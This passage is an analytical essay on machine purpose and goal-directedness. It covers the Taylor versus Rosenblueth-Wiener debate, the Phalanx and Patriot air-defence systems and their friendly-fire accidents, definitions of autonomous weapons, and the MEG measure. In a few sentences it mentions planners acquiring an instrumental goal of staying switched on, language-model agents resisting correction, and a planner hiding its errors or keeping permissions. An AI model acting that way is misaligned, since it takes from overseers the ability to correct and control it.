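In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed the philosopher Richard Taylor's criticism of the theory, a reply and a rejoinder in a single issue. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) pointed out that if behaviour is any change in relation to the surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. The 1943 paper also never defined "correlation", although its definition of a goal depends on the word. Najafi and Galison list some of Taylor's counterexamples to the theory's account of purposeful behaviour: a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by, and a roulette wheel with a lead weight on its rim.

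The brick doesn't power its own fall, so it is passive and the first division excludes it. The clock does power itself and ends up correlated with an event, so it meets the bare definition of purpose. But it isn't teleological, because that class requires negative feedback and the approach of midnight had no influence on the breakdown. If the owner had moved to another time zone, the clock would have failed at the same instant and missed midnight.

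In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the 1943 paper. They accepted that the weighted wheel is purposeful, but said it is passive while a guided missile is active. This contradicts the original scheme, in which only active behaviour can be purposeful. Taylor was right that the definition alone counts too much as purposeful, and the theory needs feedback, or something like it, to narrow it.

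Later versions of the theory had similar trouble. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes two properties that the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for in goal-directed systems: they can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and they compensate for disturbances. A marble in a bowl seems to have both, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns after a push. Nagel wanted to exclude it, so he added a third condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. The biologist Ernst Mayr denied that feedback was essential. He thought it only makes a process more precise, and that a process is goal-directed because an evolved programme guides it to an endpoint.

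The best argument in the reply was about a car chasing a man down a road to run him over. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a driver. It makes very little difference to the man on the road, who should jump out of the way in either case.

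The difference shows when the man runs inside a house. A machine that only steers towards him will hit the wall or stop, while the driver can wait outside, ring the doorbell or come back tomorrow. Rosenblueth and Wiener's method can detect this difference because it is a difference in behaviour, but only if someone watches for long enough and in enough different situations. An observer who sees the two behave similarly during one chase learns little about what either would do next.

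In his rejoinder, Taylor admitted that he had not said what he meant by purpose, and proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something in the future and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. Neither has to be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. This brings the account closer to ordinary usage, but it also weakens the case against machines. If beliefs require so little, Taylor needs a further reason to deny that the torpedo has them. McCarthy was later willing to attribute beliefs to a thermostat.

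Taylor made a stronger point when he doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. The torpedo's goal is ambiguous in the same way as the thermostat's. If it steers by sound and follows a noisy decoy, its goal looks less like hitting the ship than like keeping the noise equally loud on both sides. We say it was "trying" to hit the ship because we know what its makers wanted. Tests like this can narrow down the goal, but several descriptions may fit every test anyone has run. The reply doesn't answer this objection, which matters in practice because a defender who relies on the wrong description will be surprised when the torpedo's behavior stops matching it.

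The 1943 definition also has difficulty with failure. If a crew fires a homing torpedo into an empty sea, there is no ship with which it could reach a correlation, so it is unclear what its goal could be under that definition. Defining goal-directedness by a system's tendencies mostly solves this, because the torpedo would have turned towards a ship if there had been one.

### Serving a purpose and having one

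The philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the crew that fired it. Searle and Dretske later raised similar doubts about whose purpose a device has, but Jonas argued from biology. An animal must keep feeding itself to stay alive, so it matters to the animal whether it catches its prey. He argued that sensing and moving are not enough for purpose without some such concern to connect them. Nothing comparable is at stake for the torpedo, which is destroyed when it hits its target.

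The 1943 theory can't answer this because, by design, it covers only inputs and outputs. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that they never meant "purpose" in Jonas's sense and don't need that sense to predict the torpedo's course. Jonas's distinction bears on whether a machine has interests and on who is responsible for what it does. It is less reassuring about safety, because a planner could acquire the instrumental goal of staying switched on without having any needs of its own.

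## Phalanx, a gun that corrects its own fire

Unlike a homing torpedo, a shell can't steer after it leaves the barrel, so an automatic gun can correct a miss only by aiming its next shells better. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, does this repeatedly within a burst of a few seconds. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a giant Gatling gun (a gun with rotating barrels) and notes that the US Navy has deployed it since 1980.

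### One engagement

A search radar on the gun's mount scans for approaching objects. When it finds one, a tracking radar measures the object's distance, direction and speed. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), the control system then checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects heading for the ship at a speed between a lower and an upper limit, both of which sailors can adjust by hand. A gull fails the test because it is too slow, and an airliner passing ten kilometres away fails because its path misses the ship. If several objects pass these checks, guns of this type generally engage the most imminent threat first. Phalanx can reportedly track six targets at once, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission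 to a British parliamentary inquiry.

The computer next works out where the missile will be when the shells arrive, and the gun fires at that point. While the gun fires, the radar tracks both the shells and the missile. The computer measures the gap between them and shifts the aim to close it, which engineers call closed-loop spotting. This negative feedback corrects for factors the prediction leaves out, such as a gust of wind or a slightly misaligned barrel. The gun stops when the target no longer passes the threat test.

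To see how little time this takes, suppose a missile skims four metres above the waves at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. (These are round numbers for illustration, not Phalanx's specifications.) The curve of the Earth hides the missile from a radar 16 metres above the water until it is about 25 kilometres away, or 82 seconds from impact. Reflections from the waves may hide it for longer, so assume the gun's radar first picks it out at 6 kilometres. Assume also that the threat test takes three seconds. The shells average 1,000 metres a second and can do serious damage up to 1,500 metres away. The gun needs to destroy the missile at least 500 metres out, because wreckage from a closer hit might strike the ship.

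| Seconds after detection | Distance to missile | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 m | The radar detects the missile |
| 3 | 5,100 m | The missile passes the threat test |
| 13.5 | 1,950 m | The gun opens fire |
| 15 | 1,500 m | The first shells reach the missile and the radar measures their error |
| 16.2 | 1,150 m | The first corrected shells arrive |
| 18.3 | 500 m | Last chance for a useful hit |
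| 20 | 0 m | The missile hits the ship |

To hit the missile at 1,500 metres, the gun has to open fire when it is 1,950 metres away, because the first shells take 1.5 seconds to arrive and the missile covers 450 metres in that time. At 75 shells a second, the gun can fire about 325 useful shells. Each correction takes effect only when the newly aimed shells reach the missile, but the wait shortens as the missile gets closer. The gun has time for four corrections before the missile comes within 500 metres.

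The short range also makes prediction much easier than it was for Wiener's anti-aircraft gunners. The speed error that put their shells forty metres off target amounts to only three metres over a flight of 1.5 seconds. That is still enough to miss a missile, so the correction matters.

In this example, a sailor has about ten seconds between the threat test and the first shot, which is probably enough to approve firing at one missile. If the missile flew at 900 metres a second, it would arrive 6.7 seconds after detection and the gun would have to open fire after 3.5, leaving the sailor half a second to decide. In April 2026 the American policy group ARI proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, but excluded time-critical defensive systems. Without that exclusion, the five-second wait would make the gun open fire on the faster missile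 more than a second after it had hit.

It is unclear how often ships let the gun fire by itself. Horowitz writes that a person normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can handle. Boulanin and Verbruggen had too little information to compare rules of engagement in detail, but assumed that guns of this kind usually fire automatically while a person watches and can stop them.

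### What the gun lacks

Phalanx corrects its own fire, so unlike an ordinary gun, it is purposeful by Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition. It also predicts the paths of both the missile and the shells, a second-order prediction, and chooses between targets. On the degree view, it has considerably more agency than a thermostat.

Phalanx's choices are very limited, however. A captain facing the same missile could turn the ship, launch decoys or ask a neighbouring ship to fire, and could later send aircraft to find the launcher. Phalanx doesn't compare firing with any of these options. Its calculation of where the shells will go is a world model in a very thin sense, since it predicts the result of an action, but it covers only a second or two of flight. The computer uses it to aim the gun so that the shells meet the missile.

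Phalanx adjusts its aim throughout a burst, but its criteria for selecting targets stay the same until someone changes the settings. If it shoots at the wrong object today, it will shoot at a similar one tomorrow under the same conditions. By Dung's standard, its pre-written steps don't count as planning.

Phalanx in effect protects itself, because it is mounted on the ship it defends and would be lost if a missile sank the ship. An observer who watched only missile attacks could describe its goal as "keep the ship afloat" or "keep the gun in existence", and would predict the same shots either way.

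The two descriptions are not equivalent if the gun and the thing it defends are in different places. Suppose engineers mounted the gun on a barge and set its computer to protect a ship 300 metres away. The gun would fire at missiles heading for the ship and ignore one heading for the barge. It protects a point in its calculations, which on an ordinary warship happens to be close to the gun.

Phalanx defends its own ship, but this doesn't give it survival as a goal. If a sailor switches it off during an attack, it does nothing to prevent this, even if the next missile then destroys it. It also doesn't save ammunition for its own defence or resist removal from the ship. A planner with the instrumental goal of staying switched on would have a reason to do all of these things. Even the learning heating controller that locks its own cover could acquire one such habit from rewards, but Phalanx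 can't, because nothing in it learns from being switched off.

### Accidents inside the envelope

Horowitz writes that Phalanx "has been used safely for decades", including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. In the best-known case, on 30 January 2024, the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would cover that distance in a little over five seconds. The case shows that the gun can work in combat, but we can't estimate its failure rate from one success.

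Phalanx has not always operated safely. In October 1989, the American ship *El Paso* fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise. The gun hit the drone, then fired again as the wreck fell towards the sea. Some of the shells struck the bridge of a nearby ship, the *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material, to confuse an incoming missile. The frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody was hurt.

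The third accident happened in June 1996, when an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* to shoot at. The destroyer's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the aircraft was clear of the gun's engagement envelope.

The three checks that Boulanin and Verbruggen list don't cover what an object is, who is aboard it or what lies behind it. A falling drone can still be approaching the ship, and a crewed aircraft can fly as fast as a missile. Many air defence systems send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but Boulanin and Verbruggen say few close-range guns have this equipment. Crews therefore have to keep friendly aircraft and ships out of the way, as the *Yugiri*'s gunnery officer failed to do.

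The narrow envelope limited how far each accident could spread. The harm ended within seconds and stayed within a few kilometres of the gun, which did nothing afterwards to continue or conceal it. This is evidence that bounding a system limits harm outside the bounds, but the gun can still kill the wrong person inside them while every part works as its makers intended.

Fixed rules also make accidents easier to explain afterwards. ARI notes that older systems such as the Aegis and Patriot air defences run on simple if-then code, so engineers can trace why an input led to an output. Phalanx's threat test is similarly simple. A trained image classifier might have told the A-6 from its target, but ARI cautions that trained systems can fail without warning when conditions differ from their training data. Engineers also could no longer list in advance everything the gun would fire at. A Phalanx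 with such a classifier would be less predictable without planning any further ahead, so a system can become less predictable without gaining agency.

### Who decides to fire

Military writers disagree about whether to call Phalanx autonomous, partly because the word has several meanings. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguish three: how much control a person keeps over the machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. These can vary independently. A mine and a toaster are both simple machines that work unsupervised once set, but the mine's task is far more dangerous.

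People often describe a machine's complexity with the words "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous". An automatic device, such as a tripwire or an old-fashioned thermostat, responds to its surroundings in a simple, mechanical way. An automated one, such as a programmable thermostat, follows more complicated rules. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that nobody can predict their behaviour just by inspecting the code. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of a robot that taught itself to walk, and add that no clear boundaries separate these categories. Phalanx fits best under "automated", the term a British military document used for it, according to Watts.

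American policy nevertheless classes Phalanx as an autonomous weapon. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten by Horowitz's Pentagon office in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Phalanx can do this in automatic mode. It counts as autonomous even though a sailor can stop it, because the 2012 text explicitly included weapons that a person can override. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is meant to engage only targets that a person has selected.

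The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, though many people believe it does. According to Horowitz, the commander who authorises Phalanx's use and the operator who switches it to automatic exercise that judgment. Some autonomous weapons need two additional reviews by senior officials, one before the military starts to acquire them and another before it fields them. Phalanx is exempt from these reviews because it is purely defensive.

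The select-and-engage test reveals little about what happens inside a weapon. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that attack enemy radars. The HARM missile can stay in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useful only if a person fires it at a radar they already know about. The Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours and search a wide area for a radar that nobody has picked out, which makes it autonomous. Yet Scharre and Horowitz note that a searching weapon like the Harpy may have sensors and algorithms no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. More fuel and a different way of using a weapon can be enough to change its category.

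A lack of time can have the same effect. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe systems that protect armoured vehicles by intercepting anti-tank missiles, one of which reacts in less than a thousandth of a second. People are too slow to approve each interception at that speed, so the makers automated the decision, and these systems find, select and engage their targets alone. They need no plans or knowledge of themselves to do so.

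Scharre and Horowitz defined autonomous weapons by what a person does or doesn't decide. They avoided saying that the weapon makes a "decision", because that could raise murky questions about machine intelligence and free will. So a weapon can be autonomous in the military sense and barely be an agent. Conversely, an AI might plan a month-long air campaign, anticipate the enemy's responses and ask an officer to approve every target. If it strikes only what the officer selects, it is semi-autonomous under the directive, though it has far more of the capacities that matter on the threshold view.

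A British definition, since withdrawn, came closer to describing agency. It reserved "fully autonomous" for machines with "the ability to understand higher-level intent" that could decide on a course of action without human oversight. Phalanx clearly would not qualify. Watts argues against reviving the definition because it sets a bar that machines may never reach and differs from what other countries use. That is a good reason not to base weapons policy on it, since the policy could exclude every gun that has already hit the wrong target. But the definition does capture planning, which the American test leaves out. Navies have learned a good deal from decades of letting autonomous weapons choose when to fire, but very little of it concerns living with machines that plan.

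### The definitions in 2026

The argument over American definitions continued in 2026. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) called in July for an update, arguing that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its approval did not make them law.

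In early September, a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The agreement covered 128 countries, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The description keeps the American idea of selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, but adds that the engagement must happen "in a way that results in loss of life". It also covers any combination of weapons and other technology "operating together". An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated" combination.

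EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the change could make it hard to tell where a weapon system begins and ends. In a network, one sensor may detect a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. The boundaries of Phalanx are much easier to identify because its radars, computer and gun share one mount.

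The words about loss of life make it harder to say whether the description covers Phalanx. A government could argue that it doesn't, because Phalanx's usual targets are missiles, which carry nobody. But the text refers to what a system is *capable* of, and the *Yugiri*'s gun shot down an aircraft with two people in it. The answer doesn't depend on planning or self-modelling.

The description has not yet led to a treaty. In November, a review conference of the convention under which the experts had met failed to open treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

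## Patriot and the people who set its limits

Phalanx defends one ship against whatever is flying towards it. Patriot, which the US Army has fielded since 1984, defends airfields, cities and troops over a much larger area, in skies where most of the aircraft may be friendly. It needs more elaborate rules than Phalanx, and more people to maintain them. In 2003 the rules and the people failed twice within two weeks, and Patriot missiles killed three friendly airmen.

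### From radar track to interceptor

A Patriot battery has a radar, a command hub and up to eight launchers, according to Reuters (2026). The radar keeps a running record, called a track, of each detected object's position, height and speed. Patriot's computer sorts these tracks into kinds, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles (which go up like rockets and fall steeply on their targets), anti-radiation missiles (which home in on a radar's own signal) and friends. Phalanx's threat test, by contrast, does not depend on what an object is.

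It does this with stored rules. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer compares a track's flight profile with programmed criteria. The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), an automatic radio query and reply that few close-range guns have. The lack of a reply is one sign of a hostile missile, but a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set also sends no reply.

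The computer then ranks the threats and assigns interceptors to them. Suppose one missile will hit an airfield in 40 seconds, another will hit it in 90, and a third will land in empty desert. The computer ranks the first above the second and assigns no interceptor to the third. Patriot batteries often fire two interceptors at one target to improve the odds of destroying it. Unlike Phalanx's shells, the interceptors steer in flight. The older type, PAC-2, explodes near its target, while the newer PAC-3 has its own seeker and collides with the target.

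On the degree view, Patriot has somewhat more agency than Phalanx because it distinguishes more kinds of object and allocates a limited stock of missiles among targets. But like Phalanx, it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, and it doesn't plan or have a self-model.

### What the crew decides

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. The difference matters most when the operator is unsure. If the operator spends the whole available minute wondering what a track is, Patriot will hold fire in semi-automatic mode but fire in automatic mode.

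Hawley calls the step between the modes a discontinuity. Semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than the system Patriot replaced. The control logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and tracks are easier to misidentify. Switching to automatic mode also crosses a kind of threshold, because an operator must then act to prevent a launch, but it doesn't give the computer any ability to plan.

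The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in every step, so crews switched automatic mode on. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war with far too much faith in it. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known problems of people supervising automated systems and urged caution, but his warning had no effect. The Army later reduced the training and experience of its crews.

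### Two shootdowns

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly. The crew had followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

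By the ministry's account, people decided to launch. Their approval was a weak safeguard because they had little evidence beyond the computer's mistaken label and a silence that seemed to confirm it.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready again. In early April, radar interference produced a ballistic missile track where there was no missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, which coordinates several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but their computers were in automatic mode and needed only a ready launcher, so the first available launcher fired.

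The interceptor, a PAC-3, flew towards the supposed missile and began searching with its seeker. There was no missile, and the interceptor steered into an American F/A-18 fighter, killing the pilot. The same kind of feedback that lets a homing torpedo follow a ship had guided the interceptor to an aircraft that nobody had targeted.

Hawley's account of the second shootdown is more detailed than the official one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the American defence secretary, reported only that Patriot had classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile. It warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this judgement was hindsight, and doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged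 an aircraft.

### Why the limits failed

Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

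Identification failed on both sides. The Tornado's IFF had passed a ground check, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could query the encrypted IFF mode but lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If Hawley is right that the computer was tracking something that didn't exist, better IFF would probably not have saved the F/A-18.

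Training had not prepared the crews for either situation. The crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising generic threats, but not specific Iraqi threats or false alarms. The Army's inquiry criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Engineers call software brittle when it can't cope with unusual or ambiguous cases, and Hawley argues that rote training makes people brittle in the same way. The tactical director either didn't know what his order would do in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

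Crews also learned to trust the machine and fire early. The Defense Science Board noted that this would suit a heavy missile attack. In the Iraq war, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. Including the two aircraft, 18% of its eleven engagements were against friendly targets.

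Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is only about one in 20,000. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at those areas, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, only 0.2% of its engagements would have been against friendly aircraft. Whether it is reasonable to trust the computer could therefore depend on how many missiles the enemy fires, even if the computer's error rate stays the same.

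The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told the British Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" for the loss of the Tornado. A working IFF set would have prevented it, and a delay in firing probably would have. A better view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. Having several causes makes such a loss harder to prevent in one way, because no one person or office was responsible for all of them.

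### Limits that people have to maintain

Most of Patriot's limits depended on the codes someone loaded, the routes planners gave pilots, the status of the launchers, the rules of engagement and the crew's judgment, rather than on anything fixed in the machine. An engagement envelope of this sort lasts only as long as people maintain it. People had to adapt even the classification criteria, which were in the software, to each war.

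Neither shootdown required the machine to plan or model itself. Leaving those capacities out of a defensive system removes the danger that it will work out a way around its limits, but doesn't prevent mistaken labels or stop operators from misunderstanding the controls. A system with more information about Iraqi weapons and the routes of returning aircraft might have avoided the first mistake, but providing that information wouldn't obviously require giving the system more agency.

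Patriot's history also bears on whether a middle level of autonomy is stable. After the shootdowns, an American general asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this kind of supervision. He says an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the controls. So a weapon can become more autonomous without any change to its software if the people watching it become bored, less skilled or too trusting, and a test of the machine alone would not detect the change.

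Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. The machine isn't reliable enough to work alone, but it does enough of the work that people lose the practice and awareness they need to intervene. He objects to using the same mode everywhere, but he thinks a high level of automation is necessary in some situations, such as an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, when an operator who insisted on checking everything could let missiles through.

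### Correction without resistance

After the shootdowns, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. No Patriot fired again during that campaign. Some language-model agents have acted against people's attempts to correct them, but Patriot did nothing to resist the order. It had no goal that the order could threaten, in the sense of a future result it was planning to bring about.

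Approval from above often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Defense Science Board recommended the less drastic remedy of giving operators more control, improving IFF and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The Army made lasting changes. It increased oversight of firing decisions, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that soldiers moved on before they became proficient. Tests of new Patriot software still produced similar incidents, especially when events didn't follow the script.

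A machine that doesn't resist correction can still be hard to correct. Putting the launchers on standby was a correction, and people's confusion about it led to the second shootdown. Patriot also didn't resist when the Army made things worse by cutting training in the 1990s. But people who understood these mistakes could fix them without first having to overcome the machine. That is a substantial advantage over a planner that might hide its errors or try to keep its permissions.

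### Patriot in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Patriot crews defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles, one of which hit the base. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it the largest single Patriot engagement in US history.

In Ukraine, the main problem in 2026 was a lack of interceptors. According to the Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026), Patriot is the only system in Ukrainian service that can stop Russia's main ballistic missile, the Iskander-M. The agency estimated that the war with Iran had reduced the American stock of interceptors to no more than 35% of its prewar level. *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says* (Taradiuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine needed to stop about 150 ballistic missiles a month. If each of the 12 interceptors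 delivered monthly destroyed one missile, Ukraine would stop 8% of them, and firing two at each missile would halve that figure.

The actual result was about as bad. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November. The 8% covers all of Ukraine's air defences and includes missiles that crews had no interceptors to fire at, so it is not Patriot's success rate per shot. An aviation expert in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts* (2026) says that late satellite warnings from the United States also made crews use more interceptors.

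A more agentic computer would not have given the batteries more interceptors. Planning did help the defence when Ukraine tried to destroy Russian launchers before they could fire, but people planned those attacks and used other weapons to carry them out. A defence can include long-range planning without putting it in the machine that shoots down missiles, at least when people have enough time to plan.

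Patriot was also involved in an explosion over a neighbourhood in Bahrain on 9 March 2026, which injured 32 people. The American military blamed an Iranian drone. Bahrain later told Reuters that a Patriot interceptor had hit a drone in mid-air. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, used a video to trace the interceptor to a battery about 7 kilometres away, probably an American one. They estimated that it exploded less than about 240 metres up. They found no drone debris and thought the most likely explanation was that one of a pair of interceptors had misfired, though they could not rule out a low-flying drone or a false radar return.

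A false radar return would make the case similar to the loss of the F/A-18. A misfire would be a different kind of failure, because rules about what to shoot at can't stop an interceptor that has gone off course.

The friendly-fire losses that the American military confirmed in 2026 don't seem to have involved Patriot. In March, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American fighters, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed a report that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, though many people had first suspected a ground-based system. On 4 December, one American fighter shot down another, an F-16, near the Strait of Hormuz. Gordon (2026), in *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*, reports that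 both aircraft were defending ships and American forces from Iranian missiles and drones. All seven airmen in these incidents survived. These mistakes happened even with pilots in the attacking aircraft, so it would be too simple to blame the losses of 2003 on automation alone.

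## A mouse in a grid and the attempt to measure goal-directedness

Phalanx seems more goal-directed than a thermostat, and Patriot a little more so than Phalanx. Anyone who wants to build a defence with a moderate amount of goal-directedness needs a way to measure it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It quantifies Dennett's intentional stance, so the better a goal predicts a system's behaviour, the more the system counts as pursuing that goal.

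### Scoring the mouse

A mouse starts in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose it then moves left or right, going towards the cheese 80% of the time.

An observer who knows only that the mouse wants cheese can't predict that figure, because it also depends on how good the mouse is at getting cheese. MEG therefore covers every possible success rate, and for each one uses the most random (highest-entropy) behaviour that would achieve it. At 80%, the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on. A mouse that always found cheese on the right, and found it on the left 60% of the time, would do equally well overall. But to predict that pattern, an observer would have to assume something about the mouse besides its goal and its competence.

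The score is the amount by which the best of these predictions beats blind guessing:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *p* − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *p* is the probability that the goal-based prediction assigns to the option the system takes. With *n* options, blind guessing gives each a probability of 1/*n*. Σ adds up the differences over all the system's choices, E averages over what the system does, and max picks the success rate that predicts best. The logarithms are natural.

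For the 80% mouse, the goal-based prediction scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Blind guessing scores log ½, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain and scores 0, so the difference is 0.69.

The scores don't rise evenly with success. A mouse that turns towards the cheese 60% of the time gets 0.02, and one that does so 90% of the time gets 0.37. A mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, gets 0 because wanting cheese explains none of its behaviour, even though that behaviour is perfectly predictable. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets 0.69, because its record is as unlikely to be an accident as that of a mouse that always goes to the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who finds this odd could give such a mouse a negative score.

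They also computed MEG for a simulated walker that had to reach a goal square without stepping off a cliff, in a wind that sometimes pushed it towards the edge. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the score of the best possible walker fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that it was deliberate. When they let the algorithm search for the goal that best explained the same walk, the score was 33.6. The walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching those particular squares explained its path better than the real goal did. The same walk therefore scored twice as high when the observer considered other goals.

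### Why a thermostat outscores a chess player

MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG can't exceed the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each choice. A system reaches this ceiling if it always chooses perfectly and no other way of choosing would do as well. The ceiling is easy to calculate for three systems, using round numbers for illustration.

| System | Choices | Options at each choice | Highest possible MEG |
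|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat switching a heater on or off | 200 | 2 | 139 |
| Chess player in one game | 40 | 30 | 136 |
| Interceptor deciding whether to fire or hold | 10 | 2 | 7 |

Real scores would be lower, because many chess positions have several equally good moves and a room stays warm enough if the heater comes on a minute late. But even the upper limits are in a strange order, with the thermostat slightly above the chess player and the weapon far below both.

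This is because MEG measures evidence. Someone tossing a coin would make the interceptor's ten choices once in 1,024 tries and the thermostat's 200 choices about once in 10⁶⁰. A player choosing moves at random would find the chess player's 40 moves about once in 10⁵⁹ tries. An observer who watches the thermostat make 200 choices can be extremely sure that its behaviour fits a goal, but that doesn't make the thermostat highly goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues similarly advise reading the score as evidence, and they note that larger decision problems allow higher scores.

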